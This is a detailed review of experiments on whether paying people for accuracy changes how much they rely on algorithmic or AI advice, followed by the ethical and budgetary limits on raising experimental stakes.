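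When performance pay increases average reliance, the gain in accuracy depends on whose reliance increases. Suppose, as an invented example, that a flat costs €100 and the algorithm recommends that price. Clara first guesses €60 and David €95, and under fixed pay both give the advice a weight of 0.5. Their final errors are €20 and €2.50, an average of €11.25. Performance pay then raises their average weight to 0.6. If both move to 0.6, their average error falls to €9. If David moves to 0.7 and Clara stays at 0.5, it falls only to €10.75. Average reliance rises equally in both cases, but most of the benefit is lost in the second because only David, who needed the advice less, changed.

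The simulations make this kind of explanation plausible, but they do not show that payment improved anyone's decisions. The first two nearly assume their result, because giving everyone in a group the same higher weight on good advice will almost inevitably reduce the group's error. The third keeps people's actual choices about the advice, and its benefits were smaller and depended on the combination of payment and description. The researchers say only that variation between people "may be responsible" for the lack of a significant effect, and that the simulated effects are not consistent.

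Providing the algorithm reduced errors in price estimates far more than paying people to be accurate did. Once people had the algorithm, paying them for accuracy produced little further detectable improvement.

### Why the older studies found the opposite

Greiner and colleagues varied payment and the description of the advice, but not how good the algorithm was, how participants learned about its mistakes, or whether they saw the advice before forming an opinion. Any of these last three factors could explain why their result differs from those of Arkes and Ashton, and a few other findings suggest which explanations are likely.

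The effect of incentives on reliance may depend on the quality of the aid. *Decision aid reliance* (2011) describes an experiment in which 403 students worked under one to four pressures to perform, with an aid that was right 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The experiment tested the theory that pressure makes people more rational against the theory that pressure raises arousal, which helps up to a point and then hinders. Bonner and Sprinkle describe the same inverted U in their account of arousal theory, where effort and performance rise with arousal until it turns into anxiety.

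The students mostly behaved as the arousal theory predicts. Reliance rose to a peak as pressure increased, and further pressure could then reduce it. The exception was the most reliable aid, which was right 90% of the time. If people under pressure keep following an excellent aid but rely less on a mediocre one, this could reconcile the older studies with the pricing experiment, where people should have given the algorithm nearly all the weight. The experiment with students had only about 20 people in each of its 20 groups, so it cannot locate the turning points precisely, and pressure to perform is not the same as a bonus. But it does show that experiments with different amounts of pressure can lead to opposite conclusions about reliance even when the aid is equally good.

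Feedback may also matter. If participants learn after every case whether the rule was right, they see a 70% rule fail three times in ten. Someone with money at stake sees each failure as a lost bonus and may start looking for a way to beat the rule. Failures are less clear-cut with price estimates, because even a good one is usually off by a few euros, and a participant who doubts the algorithm can move 60% of the way towards its estimate instead of rejecting it. Ashton's study included feedback among its pressures, but comparing it with the pricing experiment cannot isolate the effect of feedback, since the two differ in many other ways.

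Overconfidence seems less able to explain the conflict by itself, although in the cost-benefit model a larger bonus can make overconfident people rely less on an aid. Greiner and colleagues measured overconfidence in a questionnaire after the task and classed 641 of the 989 people who received advice as overconfident. With plain AI advice, performance pay raised the weight of advice by 0.08 in this group and by 0.15 among the others. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance, and payment increased reliance even among overconfident people. Stronger overconfidence, perhaps in a task people believe they know well, could still reverse the effect.

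A preference for one's own judgement could also play a part. The weight of advice doesn't detect this preference well, because participants can satisfy it by keeping a little of their own estimate while moving most of the way to the algorithm's. In 2002, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues reported three experiments on a visual detection task, with almost 275 students in total, in which participants chose whether their own performance or the aid's would determine their reward. This is a stricter test, because anyone who knowingly chooses their own performance when it is less accurate gives up expected reward to rely on themselves. Repeating this choice with small and large rewards would show whether money overcomes the preference, which neither the older studies nor the pricing experiment can show.

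Another possible explanation is the order of events, which fits the timing data. In the pricing experiment, people had to give their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, and those with advice put nearly all of the additional effort that payment encouraged into that first estimate. If people instead receive a rule at the start and have to decide whether to apply it, they can only try harder by looking for something better than the rule. An experimenter could test this explanation by offering the same bonus to people who see the algorithm's estimate before they give their own and to people who see it afterwards.

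Attitudes to computers have also changed since 1986. Young people who grew up with online maps and price comparisons may find it natural to consult an algorithm when money is at stake, whereas Arkes's participants might have been more inclined to think for themselves. This is hard to test now, except by comparing people with more and less experience of such tools.

### Young participants and good advice

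The average age in each of the pricing experiment's nine groups was 24 or 25, and about half of the participants were Austrian. In most groups, around half had a university degree. Participants with a degree gave the advice about 0.06 less weight on the first flat, regardless of how the experimenters paid them. This is one reason to expect a different level of reliance among highly educated professionals, though a degree is a poor proxy for years of experience in a job.

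Greiner and colleagues compared more and less knowledgeable participants, but the results do not consistently indicate how experts would respond to payment. With plain AI advice, performance pay raised the weight of advice by 0.14 among people with little experience of Airbnb and by 0.08 among those with more. The effect of pay hardly differed with knowledge of Vienna. When participants were grouped by familiarity with the task, the increase was smaller among the less familiar (0.06) than among the more familiar (0.13). Nobody in either group priced flats under the conditions of a real job, so these results cannot replace a comparison with professionals.

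The stakes were also low. A wrong estimate cost participants at most some of their pay for one session and did not affect any host's bookings. Guessing €20 too high was also roughly as bad as guessing €20 too low. The experiment therefore could not show whether higher stakes change which recommendations people follow.

Participants could compare the algorithm's estimate with their own impression of the flat, but unlike people in the maze experiment, they could not verify it. Payment could therefore affect whether they deferred to the algorithm, but could hardly encourage them to check its advice for mistakes. Because the algorithm was usually much better than they were, the experiment provides little evidence of how the same payment would affect reliance when the advice is wrong.

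## Evidence that payment by results reduces reliance or makes it more selective

The pricing algorithm in Vienna was much better than the people who used it, so relying on it more was a good way to earn a bonus. Other researchers have paid people for accuracy when about half or nearly all of the advice was wrong. In two of these projects, people with money at stake followed bad advice less often. Three other papers report small or mixed effects, or none.

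### Film questions that the AI got wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 people in total. They asked everyone the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon or a character's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. Participants all received a base payment of £0.30 and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult the AI model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had picked details that online texts seldom mention, so the model usually made up an answer and was almost always wrong.

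They argue that following such advice cannot count as sensible delegation. But participants did not know that the advice was bad, and the researchers never told them which model it came from. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, although all three got the hardest one wrong. Someone familiar with these systems therefore had some reason to expect good advice.

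The first two experiments offered no money for accuracy. People without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in one and 44% in the other, compared with 6% and 3% for people who could consult it. In the first experiment, the model answered live and failed to respond to about 10% of requests. After that experiment, the researchers displayed one of three answers the model had given earlier.

Studies 2 to 4 added financial stakes. Half of the participants earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining to answer. The other half received only the base payment. In Study 2 (812 participants), the researchers explained the payment rule once and asked people to rate their confidence after every question. In Study 3 (843 participants), they dropped the ratings and repeated the rule on every question. Study 4 (853 participants) was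 the same as Study 3 except that the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Result | No AI, flat pay | No AI, ±$0.10 | AI, flat pay | AI, ±$0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: "I don't know" | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Study 2: correct | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 2: requests for advice, out of 6 | – | – | 5.44 | 4.93 |
| Study 3: "I don't know" | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 3: correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
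| Study 3: requests for advice, out of 6 | – | – | 5.27 | 4.53 |
| Study 4: "I don't know" | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Study 4: correct | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

With money at stake, people asked for advice less often and gave more correct answers. They still did much worse than people who had no AI.

Participants on flat pay seem to have copied nearly all the AI's suggestions. Two of the 18 prepared suggestions, a green turtle and a mostly white football kit, match entries on the researchers' list of acceptable answers. If both counted as correct, someone who copied every suggestion would have been right on about 11% of the questions. Participants with AI access and flat pay were right on 7% to 11%.

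Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that payment improved accuracy because people consulted the AI less, but this is probably only part of the reason. In Study 2, payment reduced the share of questions on which participants asked for advice by about eight percentage points. If they had answered those questions as well as people without AI did, their share of correct answers would have risen by about two points, but it rose by seven. The same calculation for Study 3 gives about two points, against an actual rise of more than five. The two-point estimates are too low if people stopped asking mainly about films they remembered well. However, participants in Study 4 could not avoid the advice, and payment still doubled their share of correct answers, so they must have overridden some of it.

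Participants might also have looked up the answers, but the researchers did not record whether they did. If payment had led many people to use a search engine, the groups without AI should have improved as well. They did so in Study 2 but not in Studies 3 and 4.

### Why "I don't know" stayed rare

Under this payment rule, someone whose answer is right with probability p earns an average of

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

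by giving it. Answering therefore pays better than declining whenever p is above one half.

In Study 2, participants with AI access and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. If they meant this as a probability, they expected to gain about 4.7 cents per question by answering, so they had no financial reason to say "I don't know". Under the stated rule, their actual answers would have lost them about 6.4 cents per question. Paying people to admit ignorance only works if they realise they are ignorant, and the AI's answers seem to have made participants less likely to realise it. Among people on flat pay, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

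The confidence rating may not be a true probability, though. People with money at stake and no AI rated their confidence at only 37.7 on average but still answered 79% of the questions. Perhaps they enjoyed guessing, or did not believe that the researchers would take money away.

Marcoccia and colleagues offer three possible explanations for AI's effect on people's willingness to decline. People may trust the AI, they may feel less reluctant to commit themselves when an answer is already available, or a fluent answer may keep them from noticing their own doubt. The experiments cannot separate these explanations. For example, one would expect high confidence if people trusted the AI, but also if its fluency had suppressed their doubts.

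The researchers predicted that money would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that this effect would be weaker when AI was available. None of the three studies supported the prediction. The estimated interactions were −0.034, −0.028 and 0.012, and none was close to significant (p = .312, .506 and .784).

The researchers conclude that AI access and financial stakes acted largely independently, but this depends on whether the change is measured in absolute or relative terms. In Study 3, payment raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by similar amounts, nine percentage points without AI and six with it. In relative terms, the rate rose by about 28% without AI and more than quadrupled with it. On that measure, payment had a stronger effect when AI was available, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The rate with AI stayed low because it had started so close to zero.

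### Puzzles with a bonus and feedback

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which an answer that comes to mind quickly is often wrong. Participants could consult an AI chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give right answers to some puzzles and wrong answers to about as many others.

The last of their three experiments tested whether incentives would make people more careful. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The other 212 received neither bonuses nor feedback. Nobody had access to the chatbot on one puzzle, which let the researchers measure unaided accuracy.

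| Result | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Followed right advice after opening the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Overrode wrong advice after opening the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct on puzzles where the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People with the bonus and feedback overrode wrong advice more than twice as often as people without them, and followed right advice slightly more often. They therefore became more selective, since general suspicion of the chatbot should have made them reject more good advice too. They still followed nearly 58% of the wrong recommendations they received.

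Shaw and Nave gave the bonus and the feedback to the same people, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Feedback alone could have produced much of the result. Someone who copies the chatbot's answer and is then told it was wrong learns that the chatbot makes mistakes. They may also realise that the puzzles contain traps, which would help them even without the chatbot. Separating the two effects would have required two more groups, one with only the bonus and one with only feedback.

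The large rise in unaided accuracy also makes the result harder to interpret. Participants' accuracy rose by 22 percentage points on the puzzle without the chatbot, and by 13 to 15 points on the others. A person who can solve a puzzle will recognise a wrong answer and agree with a right one, so participants may have become more selective because they were solving more puzzles correctly, without changing their opinion of the chatbot.

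The follow and override rates also need some caution because they cover only the puzzles for which a participant chose to open the chatbot. Participants who expected a bonus may have opened it for different puzzles, perhaps harder ones, than participants who did not expect one. The accuracy figures in the last two rows avoid this problem because they include every puzzle for which the chatbot was available. They also favour the group with the bonus and feedback.

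### Bonuses with little or no clear effect

Haduong and Smith (2024) earlier tested payment without feedback in *Raising the Stakes*. Crowd workers decided whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or written to deceive, with advice from an AI in the usual judge-advisor format. The AI was 86% accurate on its full test set, but the researchers picked reviews so that it would be wrong on about half of them, and did not tell participants how accurate it was.

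One group received a fixed payment. The researchers told the other group that each mistake would reduce a possible bonus. A mistake would cost $0.80 out of $2 for half of the reviews and $0.10 out of $1 for the other half. Everyone actually received $5 on top of the base payment, regardless of their results.

The paper concludes that people use AI advice more appropriately when the stakes are high, but its evidence for this is weak. On the high-stakes reviews, participants with performance-linked pay were more likely than the fixed-pay group to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, but no better at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong. On the low-stakes reviews, they were significantly worse than the fixed-pay group at keeping right answers when the AI was wrong. Final accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with performance-linked pay, about the same as guessing.

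The statistically significant differences were also tiny, with effect sizes of about 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. After excluding careless workers, Haduong and Smith had only 85 participants, too few to detect such small differences between people. The tests probably treated each person's many decisions as independent, which makes a result look more certain than it is.

A second experiment, with 76 participants, added explanations that highlighted words in the review. This time, high stakes did not significantly increase switching to correct advice. In the first experiment, people with performance-linked pay changed 16.3% of their answers after seeing the advice, compared with 11.6% for people on fixed pay. In the second, the figures were 11.5% and 12.6%. Either of these differences in reliance could be due to chance.

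The high-stakes bonus was also easy to lose, because three mistakes in the eight reviews it covered used up the whole $2. Someone who is right 48% of the time has about a 12% chance of making fewer than three mistakes, so a participant who realised this had little reason to try hard.

A much larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), found no useful effect of a bonus. In it, 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables and marked the value suggested for each as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They based their results on the last seven tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong.

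Every participant earned £1.95, and half learned just before they started that the most accurate 10% would receive another £0.75. This offer did not meaningfully change accuracy, the share of wrong suggestions participants accepted, or the share of right ones they rejected. Participants who knew about the prize marked slightly more suggestions as wrong, but the difference was too small to matter.

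The sample was large enough for this to be informative, since the researchers found a significant difference in accuracy of only two percentage points in the same experiment when they varied whether people who rejected a value had to type in the right one. Those who had to type it in rejected fewer suggestions, so this requirement affected people's behaviour more than the prize did.

Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been doing their best, that the prize was too small, or that people thought they had little chance of winning it. With one winner in ten, the prize was worth an average of 7.5 pence per person, or less than a penny for each table, and participants spent an average of almost a minute on each table.

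Some of the mistakes were also too hard for most participants to find. They caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of mistakes that required understanding how companies define their emissions. A larger prize might make someone reread a table, but it will not give them the knowledge of accounting rules needed to find the harder mistakes.

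Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind obtained another null result with a much larger bonus. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they asked online workers to fact-check AI-written sentences. Some worked alone, some received web searches and selected quotations, and some also saw an AI assistant's reasoning and verdict. In the bonus groups, workers who were at least 80% accurate over six or more ratings received a bonus equal to their hourly pay.

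The researchers analysed 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. It was right on about 60% of them, while people working alone were right on 67%. The bonus did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any group. On the sentences that the assistant got wrong, the bonus raised the accuracy of people working alone from 61.4% to 67.1%, a difference that was only just significant (p = .049). But the bonus did not reduce overreliance among people who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict. They still did significantly worse on these sentences than people working alone, even when both groups could earn the bonus.

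The bonus groups with an assistant took part a week after the others, which is a small weakness. The 80% accuracy threshold for the bonus may have been a greater problem. Workers in the comparison groups rated about 36 sentences each on average, and someone with 70% accuracy would reach the threshold over that many sentences only about 11% of the time. The bonus was generous, but a typical worker could easily miss it after trying hard. Workers in the bonus groups evidently made some effort, because they spent more time on each sentence.

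### Whether people move towards the source they think is better

The table compares the experiments that varied payment in this section and the last.

| Study | Accuracy of the aid | Accuracy of participants | Payment | Feedback | Effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkes and colleagues; Ashton | Imperfect but worth following | Would have gained from more reliance | Incentives or none | Varied by Ashton | Less |
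| Greiner and colleagues | Much better than participants | Far larger errors than the aid | Performance pay, tournament or fixed pay | Not varied | More |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Studies 2–4 | At most about 11% | 27–28% without AI on flat pay | ±$0.10 per answer or flat pay | None reported | Less |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3 | About 50% | 42% without AI or incentives | $0.20 and a lottery entry per correct answer, or none | After each answer, for the paid group only | More selective |
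| Haduong and Smith | About 50% | 48–49% after advice | Bonus reduced by mistakes, or fixed pay | None | Mixed and very small |
| Beck and colleagues | 3 of 7 suggestions right | About 66–68% with suggestions | £0.75 for the top 10%, or no prize | None reported | No meaningful change |
| Jain and colleagues | About 60% | 67% without AI | Bonus for 80% accuracy, or none | None reported | No reduction in overreliance |

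Payment may move people towards whichever source they believe is more accurate, themselves or the aid, which would reconcile these results. This effect follows from the cost-benefit model. It fits the pricing experiment if participants realised that the algorithm was more accurate about prices than they were. It also fits the experiments by Arkes and Ashton if their participants thought they could be more accurate than the aid.

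As with effort in the maze studies, researchers can make this hypothesis fit almost any result if they infer people's beliefs from their choices. To test it properly, they need to measure those beliefs before people choose, which most of these experiments did not do.

The film experiments come closest to testing whether payment moves people towards the source they believe is more accurate, and the results do not fit that idea well. People with access to AI were far more confident in their answers than people without it, which suggests that they thought the AI knew more than they did. Payment should then have made them consult it more, but they consulted it less and overrode it more. They moved towards their own judgement, which was more accurate than the AI, although nobody had told them so.

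Perhaps people judge each question separately. Someone may think the AI knows more about films in general but remember one character's hairstyle clearly. Payment could make this person search their memory before accepting the AI's answer. The hypothesis might then hold for single questions even though it fails for the average. To test this, researchers would need to ask people, before showing the advice on each question, how likely they and the AI are to be right.

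Even this does not easily explain why participants asked for less advice. Asking took only a click, and they could ignore the reply, so a bonus for accuracy gave them little reason to avoid advice unless they expected it to mislead them. They may have thought the bonus was meant to reward what they knew themselves, and that consulting an AI would be a kind of cheating.

Participants in Shaw and Nave's study followed good advice more and bad advice less, which does not fit a simple move towards one source either. Someone who simply follows the more accurate source would show this pattern only if they could already tell good advice from bad. Feedback or harder thinking presumably gave participants that ability.

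The hypothesis also does not apply when researchers pay for something other than accuracy. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, for example, an extra reward for independent answers reduced reliance even on images where the AI was likely to do better.

The null results are harder to judge. In the emissions experiment, an average effect of zero could hide increased reliance among some participants and decreased reliance among others. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their participants about AI a week before the task, and those with more negative attitudes accepted fewer wrong suggestions. If payment makes people act on their beliefs, the prize should have made the sceptics reject more suggestions and the enthusiasts accept more. The researchers tested whether the effect of the prize depended on the other experimental conditions, but they do not report whether it depended on attitudes, which they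 could test with their existing data.

In a more convincing account, payment has both effects in the cost-benefit model, making people more willing to defer and giving them more reason to check. The added reason to check helps them reject bad advice only if they have some way to find the mistake. Participants could search their memory of a film, work through a puzzle or trace a path through a maze, but they had no similar way to check the pricing algorithm. In the emissions experiment, many lacked the knowledge to find the hardest mistakes.

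This account explains more of the results, but the experiments differ in too many ways to confirm it. The form of payment could also explain the results. The film and puzzle experiments paid for each answer, and participants in the film experiments could more than double their small base payment. The two clearest null results came from experiments that offered a single bonus, which many participants could expect to miss. A researcher could test this explanation by comparing the prize from the emissions experiment with a payment for each correct answer, using the same task and keeping the average cost equal.

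A trial now under way could better test the role of beliefs. In *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) registered a plan to recruit 400 people to count objects in images under time pressure. Participants earn $0.25 for each correct answer and lose $0.125, $0.25 or $0.375 for each wrong one, depending on their group. The AI's recommendations are right two-thirds of the time. Following them without checking would therefore earn an average of about $0.125, $0.083 or $0.042 per answer, so it is profitable even with the largest penalty.

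The researchers will ask participants how accurate they think the AI is and pay them for good estimates. They will also ask how many tasks participants think they got right with and without the AI. One of the first two recommendations will be right and the other will be off by one, in random order. Some people will see the AI fail first and others will see it succeed first, so their beliefs about it should differ for reasons unrelated to their personality or skill.

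Participants will also state the most they would pay to use the AI in a final round. The computer then draws a price at random, and they buy access at that price if it is no higher than their stated maximum. This gives them a reason to be honest, because the amount they state determines whether they buy but does not affect the price.

The trial has no group on flat pay, so it can compare larger penalties with smaller ones but cannot measure the effect of payment itself. According to its registry entry, which lists no results, the experiment is scheduled for 30 September to 7 October 2026. If payment makes people rely more on the source they trust more, larger penalties should increase use of the AI among participants who think it counts better than they do and reduce it among those who think it counts worse.

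## Ethical and budgetary limits on raising the stakes

The largest penalty in Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky's counting trial is $0.375 for a wrong answer. To make participants feel stakes closer to a surgeon's, researchers could frighten them more, take money from them or offer much larger bonuses. Ethics rules restrict all three, and large bonuses can quickly use up a research budget.

### Harm, distress and consent

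Ethics boards at American universities apply the principles of the 1979 Belmont Report, which the US Department of Health and Human Services publishes online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The national commission that wrote it ruled out brutal or inhumane treatment and wanted researchers to limit other physical, psychological and economic risks to those their study needs. An experimenter therefore cannot let participants get hurt when they follow bad advice, and must have a good reason even to scare them. The commission gave no formula for weighing fear against useful knowledge, so ethics boards have to judge each case.

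In the virtual-height experiment, the invitation warned people about the height and the possible fall, a questionnaire screened out anyone with a severe fear of heights, and participants knew they could take off the headset or stop at any time. The researchers also avoided creating a stronger sense of danger because they thought it might be close to unethical. Precautions like these probably weaken the effect of the danger, partly because the people it would frighten most may never sign up.

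Researchers who stage a surprise emergency have to hide it from participants. The Belmont Report allows this only if the study requires it, any undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is a suitable plan to debrief participants. The staged fire needed secrecy because few people would flee a fire they knew was fake. It is harder to say whether the risk was minimal, since a frightened person can trip in a smoky corridor. A review board might accept that risk for students in a university building but not for patients in a hospital.

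Payment can also interfere with consent. The commission distinguished coercion, which is threatening someone with harm to make them take part, from undue influence, which is offering them an excessive or improper reward. It added that an offer most people could safely consider may become undue influence for someone especially vulnerable, and it listed the economically disadvantaged among the groups that need protection.

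Large payments are most worrying when an experiment is unpleasant or risky. If the virtual-height experiment had paid €1,000 instead of €15, someone terrified of heights might have lied on the questionnaire to get in. The same offer would be less worrying for an hour of guessing the prices of flats, which involves very little danger. But even in a safe experiment, failing to win a large bonus can be distressing, for example when someone behind on their rent loses $1,000 because they relied on an aid that the experimenter had programmed to be wrong.

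Ethics boards also regulate how researchers describe payment. The University of Nevada, Reno's *308. Recruitment Incentives/Payment for Participation* requires researchers to tell people before they enrol how much they can receive, when they will receive it, what they have to do for it, and the odds of winning any draw. Grand Valley State University's *Raffle Guidance* (2022) adds that a prize should not be so valuable that it unduly influences people. Anyone who wins $50 or more must also give their name, home address and social security or tax number, so participants who win a large prize can lose their anonymity.

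### Why participants rarely risk their own money

A surgeon who makes an error can lose income and reputation. But an experimenter who asked participants to bring $100 and risk losing it would deliberately expose them to economic harm, and would probably attract an unusual group of volunteers. Experimenters therefore usually hand out money first and let participants lose only that, so at worst participants leave with just their base pay.

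If participants receive $30, make 30 decisions and lose $1 for each wrong one, someone who gets 24 right earns $24. They would have earned the same by starting with nothing and gaining $1 for each right answer, so the loss exists only in how the experimenter describes the payment. The description may still matter, since losses tend to weigh more than gains, but people may not mind much about losing money they were given minutes earlier.

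Experimenters can try to make the money feel more like the participant's own, for example by paying it a week earlier or having people earn it in a dull first task. Large losses are still expensive to arrange. If a study has 30 decisions and each mistake costs $10, each participant needs $300 at the start to cover the worst outcome, and someone who is right 80% of the time keeps $240.

Participants lose their own time when poor performance lengthens the session. However, the commission also expected researchers to let people withdraw at any time. The threat of a longer session therefore motivates participants only if they want to stay or would lose their pay or course credit by leaving, and an ethics board may not allow that penalty.

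### Fair pay for people who do badly

Participants who try hard and score badly have still given up their time. This is more concerning when the experimenter plants errors in the aid's advice, because the experimenter then partly decides how many participants fail.

Prolific requires researchers to pay participants at least £6 or $8 an hour and recommends £9 or $12. It raised the minimum from £5 or $6.50 in April 2022, the first change since 2014 (Haycraft Mee, 2022, *Increased minimum participant reward*). Base pay alone must meet the minimum, without counting bonuses or raffle prizes. Researchers therefore cannot pay only for correct answers, and must take any penalties out of a separate bonus.

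High stakes can accidentally push a study's pay below the minimum hourly rate. According to Prolific's *Underpaying studies*, the platform calculates the hourly rate from the median time participants take. Suppose a researcher pays $2.70 for a study expected to take 20 minutes, or $8.10 an hour. If an accuracy bonus makes people check the advice more carefully and the median rises to 25 minutes, the rate falls to $6.48. The researcher then has to pay everyone more, regardless of any bonuses they have already earned.

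Low base pay may also affect who takes part. Prolific cites research by Aksoy and Nevo (2025) in which the lowest pay people would accept was related to their attention span and economic preferences. A badly paid study might therefore attract people who are unusually likely or unlikely to check an aid's output. The concern is reasonable, although Prolific has a financial interest in recommending higher pay because it charges a percentage of what researchers pay participants.

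A decent base payment can make a small bonus seem trivial. In *Dealing with Uncertainty*, a trip-planning experiment that Kaur and colleagues use as a case study, participants earned £8 an hour plus 20 pence for each accurate answer. They earned £8.44 an hour on average, so the bonus was only about 5% of their pay. Cutting the base pay would make the bonus matter more, but it would hurt the participants who do worst.

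### Threats that researchers do not carry out

Researchers can avoid imposing a loss by threatening one and then paying everyone anyway. Psychologists sometimes allow this kind of deception, while experimental economists generally forbid it. *Experimental methods* (Gneezy, 2026) describes both sets of rules. The American Psychological Association permits deception only when no effective honest method is feasible. It also requires researchers to explain the deception as early as they can, no later than the end of data collection, and to let participants withdraw their data. The journal *Experimental Economics* does not consider papers that involve deception.

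Some economists object that lying is immoral and that researchers have a duty to make the payments they promise. They also worry that someone who has caught one researcher lying may doubt the next, and a bonus can motivate people only if they believe they will receive it.

The evidence for this worry is mixed. Gneezy cites an experiment by Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), who deliberately deceived some participants, told them so afterwards and invited them to a later study. Fewer of the deceived participants returned, and many who returned changed their behaviour. But in a 2002 review, Ortmann and Hertwig found little evidence that deception damages a laboratory's wider reputation, although they agreed that people become suspicious after being deceived.

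Online participants often cannot tell whether a psychologist or an economist is running a study. Debriefing may make the problem worse, because it teaches participants that a threatened deduction may never happen. Gneezy suggests keeping the strict rule against deception in economists' physical laboratories and letting online researchers mislead people as long as they do not state outright falsehoods. A threat the researcher never intended to carry out would break even this looser rule.

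False threats about pay are also hard to defend under the psychologists' rule, because researchers usually have an honest alternative. They can announce a bonus, explain how mistakes will reduce it, and then reduce it, which costs less than paying everyone in full. Ebinger and colleagues threatened a deduction but then paid everyone in full. This spared people from losing money through failures that the experimenter arranged, but the threat was still false. The staged fire is easier to justify, because researchers could not have surprised the volunteers honestly.

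Economists would also object to some simulated aids. They generally accept withholding information, so an experimenter could choose not to reveal which recommendations are wrong. But telling participants that an AI produced suggestions the researchers wrote is a false statement. Researchers can avoid this by using a real system and choosing cases it gets wrong, as Haduong and Smith did with their hotel reviews.

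A method that Gneezy praises would be less suitable for reliance experiments. Eckel and Wilson (2007) told participants that some of their opponents in a game were simulated, and paid them only for games against real ones. If participants knew they would not be paid for trials with planted errors, they would have good reason to follow every recommendation.

### How 97 papers set their payments

Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 papers, searching up to November 2023 and excluding studies that relied solely on students or an organisation's own employees. Their payment counts contain an error. They report 47 papers with both a base payment and a bonus, 41 with only a base payment and five with only a bonus, which add up to 93, but only 88 papers described either kind of payment. Subtracting the 47 papers with both from the review's totals of 83 with base pay and 52 with a bonus leaves 36 with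 only base pay and five with only a bonus, which fits the total of 88. The figure of 41 is probably the number of papers that mentioned just one kind of payment (36 plus five).

| Payment described | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Base payment and bonus | 47 |
| Base payment only (corrected) | 36 |
| Bonus only | 5 |
| No mention of incentives | 8 |
| Not accounted for | 1 |
| Total | 97 |

Few of the papers justified their payment amounts. Some researchers cited a minimum wage or a platform's recommendation for base pay, but hardly any discussed how they had chosen the size of a bonus. Kaur and colleagues do not give an exact count of papers without a justification. The figure they mention when discussing arbitrary base pay, 83 of 97, is the number of papers that mentioned base pay at all.

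Unless a paper explains its incentives, readers cannot tell whether the researchers expected a 5-cent bonus to change anyone's behaviour or offered it out of habit. Only 12 of the 97 papers discussed how incentives might have affected their results. In a couple of cases, the researchers misinformed participants about the bonus. In one, they told people that at least the top half would receive $2 for thorough work, then paid it to everyone.

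Kaur and colleagues propose five steps for designing payments. Researchers should decide what they want the payment to achieve, set a fair base payment, and design any bonus around the behaviour they want to encourage. They should then ask participants whether the pay seemed fair and motivating, and consider how the payment may have affected the results. Kaur and colleagues recommend pilot studies to find out how long the task takes and whether people think the pay is sufficient.

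They also provide a template for reporting payments. Researchers fill in the purpose of the payment, the hourly base rate and the reason for it, the maximum bonus, and the rule that converts performance into money. Researchers also report the average and median amounts participants actually received. This would make studies much easier to compare, because a possible bonus of $5 means little if most participants won nothing. It would help to also report the exact words used to explain the payment to participants, since none of the five steps specifically covers this.

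Kaur and colleagues applied the steps to two published papers but did not rerun the experiments, so nobody knows whether the changes would have improved them. One suggestion might have made the trip-planning experiment worse. That experiment compared easier and harder tasks, and they considered paying more for the harder ones to make up for the extra effort. They argue that researchers could then more confidently attribute a fall in performance to task difficulty. But the groups would differ in both difficulty and pay, so it would be harder to tell which had affected performance. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge only that participants might find unequal pay unfair.

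### What a large bonus costs

Researchers who want to offer a large bonus honestly also need enough participants to measure its effect. Suppose they compare two groups and expect a standardised difference of 0.2, which means that the group averages differ by a fifth of the standard deviation between individuals. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

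2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / 0.2² ≈ 393

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. With 786 people in total, a bonus that averages $1 costs $786, and one that averages $100 costs $78,600.

Researchers also have to pay for participants' time and recruitment. According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, academic researchers pay a fee equal to one third of everything participants receive, including bonuses. The table assumes a 20-minute study at the recommended $12 an hour and excludes any tax on the fee.

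| Cost for 786 people | Average bonus $1 | Average bonus $10 | Average bonus $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonuses | $786 | $7,860 | $78,600 |
| Base pay at $4 each | $3,144 | $3,144 | $3,144 |
| Platform fee | $1,310 | $3,668 | $27,248 |
| Total | $5,240 | $14,672 | $108,992 |

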